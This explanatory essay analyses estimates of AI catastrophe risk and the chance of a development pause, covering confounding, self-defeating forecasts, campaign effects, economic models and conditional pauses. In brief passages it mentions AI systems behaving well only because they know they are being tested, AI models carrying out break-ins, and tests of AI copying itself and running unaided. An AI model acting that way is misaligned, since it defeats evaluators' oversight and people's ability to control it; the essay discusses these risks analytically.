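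It cancels out because each developer assumes that the other will deploy anyway. If both could stop, each would get a payoff of zero, and a larger expected catastrophe would make stopping together more attractive. Tan contrasts this result with models of the choice before a race starts, in which a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. A warning shot therefore seems more likely to produce a pause if it gets governments to negotiate than if it only frightens the companies.

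A disaster might also come too late to make a pause possible. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models. Governments may not be able to tell when this has happened. If a disaster came afterwards, every major government could want a pause, but none of them could enforce it.

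### Learning of a pause and causing one

Shared causes create a trap for anyone who compares P(doom|pause) with P(doom|no pause) to see how much a pause would help. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy:

| | Hard world | Easy world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of doom without a pause | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of doom with a pause | 30% | 5% |

Three-quarters of pauses happen in the hard world, so P(doom|pause) is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 5%, or about 24%. If there is no pause, the chance of being in the hard world is about 44%, and P(doom|no pause) is about 32%, only 8 points higher.

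If someone could cause a pause in either world, the chance of doom would fall from 60% to 30% in the hard world and from 10% to 5% in the easy one. On average, it would fall by 17.5 points, from 35% to 17.5%. The 8-point gap is smaller because learning of a pause, unlike causing one, is also evidence of being in the hard world.

The gap changes with the chance of a pause in each world, even if the effect of pausing stays the same:

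| Chance of a pause in the hard and easy worlds | Doom given a pause | Doom given no pause | Average cut from causing a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 24% | 32% | 17.5 points |
| 60% and 5% | 28% | 25% | 17.5 points |
| 10% and 30% | 11% | 38% | 17.5 points |

In the row with 60% and 5%, pauses look harmful even though a pause halves the risk in both worlds. The last row fits Alexander's view that pauses are more likely in optimistic worlds. In that row, the gap exaggerates the benefit of a pause.

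Statisticians write P(A|do(B)) for the probability of A if someone makes B happen, to distinguish it from P(A|B). In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D helps a little at most.

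Dynomight criticises *conditional prediction markets*, in which the organiser cancels all bets unless a particular event happens. A market on AI disasters that counted only if governments paused would have the same problem as the gap in the example. Leaders might agree to a pause because they had seen secret evidence of danger, so traders should expect more disasters in futures with a pause than the effect of the pause alone would suggest. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes the same point with an American election, where whether a particular foreign leader stays in power could affect both who wins and whether a nuclear attack follows.

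Letting the market make the decision doesn't clearly solve the problem. Dynomight imagines a market that will flip whichever of two coins has the more expensive contract, with each contract paying $1 for heads. One coin has a 60% chance of heads. The other is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. A trader should pay more for the trick coin's contract, because if other people discover that the coin always lands tails, the price will fall and the trader will get a refund. One commenter replies that this reasoning holds only while the trader's own bid doesn't decide which coin the market flips, so the market might still choose well even if its prices are misleading.

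Forecasters can avoid some of the confusion by holding the shared causes fixed. An interviewer could describe one world in detail, including how hard alignment is and whether there has been a warning shot, and ask forecasters for the chance of doom in that world with and without a pause. This won't remove the effect of shared causes that the description leaves out.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

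Publishing a P(doom) could affect whether governments pause. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that COVID-19 cases will rise. If the forecast leads officials to impose social distancing, cases may stay low, making the forecast wrong. Such a forecast is *self-defeating*, while a *self-fulfilling* forecast helps make itself true.

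Suppose doom is 10% likely with a pause and 30% likely without one, and governments will pause only if the published P(doom) is at least 20%. Forecasters then can't publish an accurate number, because any forecast of 20% or more leads to a pause and lowers the risk to 10%, while any lower forecast leads to no pause and leaves the risk at 30%.

A comment under *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that an accurate forecast is usually possible if people respond gradually. For example, if the chance of a pause always equals the published P(doom), publishing 25% leads to a P(doom) of 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.75, which is 25%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a *fixed point* and shows that ordinary scoring rules may not reward it. If the event were a survivable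 disaster with the same probabilities, a forecaster would get the best expected Brier score by publishing about 29%. The higher forecast would make a pause more likely and lower the real chance of disaster to about 24%, and forecasters can expect better Brier scores on events that are easier to predict.

The usual remedy is to publish a separate forecast for each response, in this case 10% with a pause and 30% without. Both can be right whatever governments do. Boeken and colleagues show that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and the response and outcome have no hidden common cause. The second condition fails here because whether the world is hard or easy affects both the chance of a pause and the chance of a catastrophe. If an alarming report raised the chance of a pause to 50% in both worlds, P(doom|pause) would fall from 24% to 17.5%, even though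 a pause would work as well as before. Forecasters would need to publish separate figures for each world.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that some of the disagreement about AI risk comes from unstated assumptions about how people will respond to it. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert argues that people often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster, and gives the Y2K computer bug as one example. Forecasters who make this mistake about AI will give too high a P(doom). They may also have a motive to leave out the response, because a lower figure that assumes people will be alarmed could make them less alarmed.

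Forecasters' concern about how an estimate will sound can affect the number they publish. Alexander says he rounds to 20% partly because people get angry about overly specific figures like 18%. He admits he may be too attached to a number that "doesn't sound too high or too low".

### Does alarm lead to action?

Hubinger's post may have prompted one political act, Darren Jones's letter urging a treaty. Nobody can say whether Jones would have written it without the post, and the letter didn't lead to a pause.

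Experiments on public opinion give mixed results, and they mostly test arguments or emotions rather than a P(doom). In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes her master's project at Oxford with 1,200 Americans. Some read a frightening article about AI risk, some a hopeful one and some a mixture, and a control group read none. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause the most. It also raised the share of people who called the existential risk extremely high, from 2% to 9%. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Because she used only one article of each kind, something other than tone could also explain the result.

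The Harvard event also changed people's opinions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the mean estimate rose by about six points, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But nobody checked whether the audience acted on these views afterwards.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that extinction was a poor theme for mobilising people. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which was most and which was least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. This doesn't contradict Johanna's result, because a message can increase support for a pause and still be less compelling than one about children. People's choices between messages also can't show whether any of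 the messages would lead them to act.

Talk of doom might even increase the danger by ending up in AI training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about aligned AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The added documents were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show that published P(doom) estimates have this effect.

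No study seems to have directly tested whether a low P(pause) discourages people from working towards a pause. The nearest evidence comes from elections. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) found in experiments that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result and less likely to vote. Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters* (2018) reports that very high and very low probabilities reduced voting in a game designed to study this choice. A P(pause) of 3% might similarly discourage a campaigner or diplomat from trying. But people who think a pause is their only hope might try harder, and they have far more at stake than a voter does.

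A low P(pause) could also be self-fulfilling if governments believed it. In the race game described earlier, when losing control is five times as bad as winning is good, each state does best by copying its rival. Given the game's scores, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 19% likely to pause. Both states would therefore race if they believed a forecast of 10%, which would make the forecast seem correct, and both would pause if they believed a forecast of 90%. Leaders' statements probably matter more than forecasters' numbers, because a president who says the other side will never stop is also hinting that their own side won't.

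## How are the numbers used to choose a strategy?

Besides P(doom), a person deciding whether to work for a pause needs to estimate how much the work would raise P(pause) and how much a pause would lower the risk. The second estimate is the effect of causing a pause, which can differ from the gap between P(doom|pause) and P(doom|no pause).

Fall in P(doom) = rise in P(pause) × fall in risk from a pause

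If a pause would cut P(doom) by 20 percentage points, say from 30% to 10%, a campaign that raises P(pause) by one point cuts P(doom) by 0.2 points. If doom means that everyone dies, that saves about 16 million lives on average. The 20-point cut is only an example, and Alexander's guesses about his P(doom) with and without a pause imply a cut of about 10 points, which would halve the result.

### A pause or better safety research?

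In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander also estimates that P(doom) would be 20 points lower with a really good alignment team that has years to work and lots of computing power than with a mediocre team that its company treats as an afterthought. If P(doom) falls evenly between the two cases, moving 1% of the way from the bad case to the good one also lowers it by 0.2 points. With these figures, the choice between safety research and working for a pause depends on whether that 1% improvement is easier to achieve than a one-point increase in P(pause).

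The value of working on a pause depends on how much the work changes P(pause), so a low P(pause) isn't enough to rule it out. Raising P(pause) from 3% to 5% does more good than working on a pause that is 60% likely whatever anyone does. The starting level still matters for some kinds of work. In the earlier three-step example, governments were 30% likely to agree, and the other two steps had a 50% chance each. Raising the chance that an agreement is adequate from 50% to 60% would add 1.5 percentage points to P(pause). If governments were only 3% likely to agree, the same work would add 0.15 points. The chance of an agreement should therefore matter a lot to someone who designs inspection systems, but a campaigner who can raise that chance by one point adds the same amount to P(pause) whether it starts at 3% or 30%.

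The two strategies also overlap, because Alexander's good team needs years that a pause could provide. Adding his 20 points to the full benefit of a pause would therefore count some of the benefit twice. He thinks the best futures include both, and that small differences in a person's talents matter more than which strategy is better overall.

Safety research can also lead companies to take more risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish developers who value their own survival would accept larger risks than is best for humanity. A company that refuses to launch a system with a 20% chance of disaster might launch it once a new technique cuts the chance to 10%. The technique would then have raised the actual risk from zero to 10%.

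### How much safety does a delay buy?

A pause helps only if people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. The scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the lab stopped, so the lab can delay by up to 12 months without being overtaken.

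Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a limit of roughly 1% a month allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all the lab's computing power. Together they would take about 17 of the 30 months the lab has for everything. The plan is therefore impossible unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

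Gan's solution is to do safety research first and then repeat the original development path. The lab's computing power quadruples every year, so a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow the same path, instead of half. One version of this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services under this version.

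If a pause cut P(doom) from 75% to 8%, each extra percentage point of P(pause) would lower P(doom) by 0.67 points. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan's figures come from forecasters' judgments. In the model, the danger from running existing AI grows every month, while the danger from building stronger AI depends on how far developers go. If safety research achieved nothing, slower development would increase the first danger without reducing the second.

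### Counting years of life

People can agree about what a pause would do and still disagree about whether its benefits outweigh its harms. In an online debate, one participant imagined a 55% chance that AI kills everyone within five years. In this scenario, a public campaign could win a five-year pause that removes that danger, but it would harm later safety efforts and so raise the total chance of doom from 82% to 89%.

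Another participant worked out what this would mean for people alive now, assuming that they have 40 years left on average:

Gain from the pause: 55% × 5 years = 2.75 years

Loss later: 7% × 30 years = 2.1 years

The 30 is presumably what people would have left when the later danger arrives. On balance each person gains about eight months, even though humanity is more likely to die out.

The participant who made this calculation doubted the inputs. Counting the full 55% assumes that the campaign is certain to win an effective pause, but it might fail and still cause the 2.1-year loss. If that loss happens either way, the campaign needs a better than 76% chance of success to be worthwhile.

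Counting future generations reverses the answer, because this particular pause lowers humanity's chance of survival from 18% to 11%. Humanity therefore loses almost two-fifths of its expected future, which could contain vastly more people than are alive today. Counting future generations strengthens the case for a pause that lowers the total risk. *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that even if the risk is only 5%, a five-year pause that cuts it to 4% would clearly be good, despite the preventable deaths in the meantime.

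Those deaths are the main subject of Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make AI risk a serious subject, counts only people alive now. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, leaving everyone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now gives people longer lives on average than never launching when

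(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die soon.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait, because comparing a launch with never launching is little help in judging a five-year pause. His basic model gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. About 12% of people would then die during a five-year wait, far too many to justify cutting the risk from 5% to 4%. But that death rate implies about 200 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. If the risk starts at 5%, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 2.4 percentage points at his modelled death rate, or about 0.7 points at the actual one. A five-year pause that cuts the risk from 5% to 4% still fails this test, because it cuts the risk by only 0.2 points a year.

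The best delay also depends on how fast safety improves. A long wait helps little if progress is very fast, because most of the gains come early, or if it is very slow, because waiting then achieves little. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers first have a system capable of general intelligence, because researchers can then study the system itself. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to build that system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

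In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom argues that older people have more to gain from an early launch, but Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse which choice minimises existential risk, but set that aside. His results therefore can't show which timing is best overall.

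Someone who cares only about humanity's survival still has a reason not to delay superintelligence forever. Alexander guesses that during a 30-year pause people would have a 5% chance of destroying themselves with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. Together, that is roughly half a percentage point a year. If superintelligence would otherwise remove these dangers, each year of pause would have to cut the risk from AI by about that much to keep the total risk from rising. Alexander thinks even a 30-year pause would probably do more good than harm, and calls pauses of about five years "no-brainers".

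### What the economic models recommend

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster growth. In their main example, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner values wellbeing 3% less for each year it lies in the future. The answer depends enormously on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer:

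| θ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is 1, doubling consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, so decades of explosive growth are worth a large risk. When θ is 1.5, wellbeing has a ceiling, so no amount of wealth can justify more than a small risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most estimates of people's risk aversion are above 1.

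The 0.28% also depends on how close people already are to that ceiling. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to make life better than death, which puts them within half a percent of the ceiling. If they consumed only 50 times that minimum, the same formula would allow a risk of about 9%. The model is therefore poor evidence for any particular limit on risk, though it is good evidence that the choice of θ matters.

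Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, had found a similar pattern in 2024. His model favours explosive growth over safety only if θ is close to 1 or AI greatly extends people's lives, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025). This helps explain why Bostrom, who counts centuries of extra life, accepts so much more risk than Growiec and Prettner, who count extra consumption.

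The models differ less on paying for safety. Even with θ at 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, provided the spending is effective. In most versions of his full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even without counting future generations. Jones points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

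If a life is valued at $10 million, the 0.2-point fall in P(doom) from one extra point of P(pause) is worth $20,000 per person, or almost $7 trillion for the United States alone. A campaign would cost far less than that. But a side effect of the campaign that raised P(doom) by 0.2 points would do equally large harm, so even small side effects matter.

Counting future generations would make the stakes even larger. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think that democratic governments can't base policy on it and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

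### Do experts think the risk is acceptable?

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared the risk that 111 American national security professionals expected with the risk they would accept. The survey ran from April 30 to July 15, 2026. About a quarter of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

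They also said how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. About 35% set the limit below 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more. Another 24% were too unsure to name a limit.

Of the 56 people in the survey who gave definite answers to both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. About 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put both in the same range and 22 put the risk lower. So fewer than half clearly thought the risk was unacceptable, and some of the 9 who put both in the same range may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit.

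The sample came from professional networks and personal recommendations, so it may include too many people already interested in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI, supported the survey. Most of the summer's break-ins by AI models became public after the survey closed, so the respondents might be more worried now.

Even if a clear majority of people estimated a higher risk than they would accept, that wouldn't show that a pause is the right response. Someone who expects a 10% risk and would accept 1% has good reason to want the risk reduced, but may think safety research would do that better than a pause.

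### How could a pause make things worse?

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects, build an oppressive enforcement system, or turn a short pause into a permanent ban. Three other objections are most relevant to whether a pause would lower P(doom).

One risk of a pause is that developers stockpile computing power. Gan notes that the amount used to train AI has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If the supply kept growing at that rate through a two-year pause, developers would have 16 times as much when it ended, and AI could advance suddenly instead of in steps that people can learn from. Governments could limit chip production or raise the cap on its use slowly. In Gan's plan, the extra computing power helps if the limits still hold when development resumes, because the lab can repeat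 its earlier development with a small share of its computing power and use the rest for safety.

A pause could also let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose the risk is 20% if a careful developer builds superintelligence and 40% if a careless one does, and a pause lets the careful one cut its risk to 10%. The pause raises the overall risk if it gives the careless developer more than a one-in-three chance of building it first. This is a strong objection to a long pause by one company or country, but a much weaker one to an agreement that covers the main rivals and lets them check on each other.

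The third objection is that a failed attempt could discredit later ones. A commenter on *AI pause can be the best course of action* imagined a huge campaign in 2024 to stop GPT-5, followed by similar campaigns against GPT-6 and GPT-7. If each failed and nothing terrible happened, people might laugh at the idea of a pause just when they needed one. The post's author agreed that timing matters, but wanted critics to judge the best realistically achievable pause rather than a careless one.

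Events since then have provided little evidence for this fear. Developers ignored the 2023 letter and no global disaster followed, yet public support for a pause held up, and in 2026 the leaders of the biggest labs endorsed slowing down. Support might have grown faster without the letter, but its failure clearly didn't stop people from taking the idea seriously.

Bad side effects can go into the calculation alongside the benefits. If a campaign raises the chance of a good pause by two points and of a bad one by three, and these would cut the risk by 20 points and raise it by 5, the campaign still helps:

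0.02 × 20 − 0.03 × 5 = 0.25 points off P(doom)

If the good pause cut the risk by only 5 points, the same campaign would raise P(doom) by 0.05 points. Alexander worries about badly designed pauses for this reason, and about activists who attack alignment researchers and the most safety-conscious labs. He still supports more campaigning for a pause, "nervously but committedly".

### Why similar estimates lead to opposite strategies

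In another online debate, one participant put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4% and opposed a pause. A second put it at about 6% and wanted a well-timed pause of about two years.

The supporter and the opponent of a pause disagreed mostly about what researchers would do with the time. The opponent thought that good safety research depends on building AI and using it in the real world, so a one-year pause would achieve little. The supporter expected that, without a pause, people might have only a few months between AI that can do all AI research and AI far beyond human ability, and that developers might spend about 7% of their effort on safety in that time. A pause could give them two years with 70% of their effort on safety, which the supporter thought would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a third or a half.

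They also disagreed about power and about what counts as a disaster. The opponent feared that the institutions needed to enforce a pause would make the world less free. The supporter thought very fast progress was more likely to leave a few people in charge, because nobody else would have time to react. The supporter also gave a 30% chance of a takeover, most of which isn't counted in the 6% because people might survive it.

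The supporter considered a takeover roughly as bad as 60% of people dying, and a year's delay as bad as 0.5% of people dying. Given those values, a year's delay is worthwhile even if it only lowers the chance of a takeover from 30% to 29.25%. The opponent gave more weight to the longer and richer lives that AI might bring to people alive today, and so considered each year of delay a greater loss.

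### Pausing only when there are signs of danger

A *conditional pause*, like the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, is a possible compromise because it starts only after a warning sign, such as a failed test. One contributor to a debate about pausing proposed testing whether AI systems can copy themselves and keep running without help. A developer would have to stop improving a system that completed, for example, 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability.

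This has several advantages over an immediate ban. As with a surgical pause, safety researchers get to study more advanced systems. Companies don't have to give up anything they are already doing, and people who disagree about P(doom) can still agree not to build something that tests show is dangerous. The rule is harder to explain, though, and companies might try to manipulate the tests. Another participant replied that treaties take years, so governments can't wait for a failed test before they start negotiating.

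Tests may also be too crude to guide the decision. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If the system doesn't change between tests, one with an 80% risk has less than a 1% chance of passing three in a row, compared with 51% for one with a 20% risk and 73% for one with a 10% risk. Three passes would rule out the worst systems but hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Real tests could be even less reliable, since a system with dangerous goals might behave well because it knows it is being tested.

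A condition based on speed would avoid some of these problems. The supporter of the two-year pause suggested slowing development just enough to leave at least two and a half years between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human ability. People who expect that transition to take ten years anyway would give up almost nothing by agreeing, and the condition would add more than two years if the transition would otherwise take four months, as some fear.
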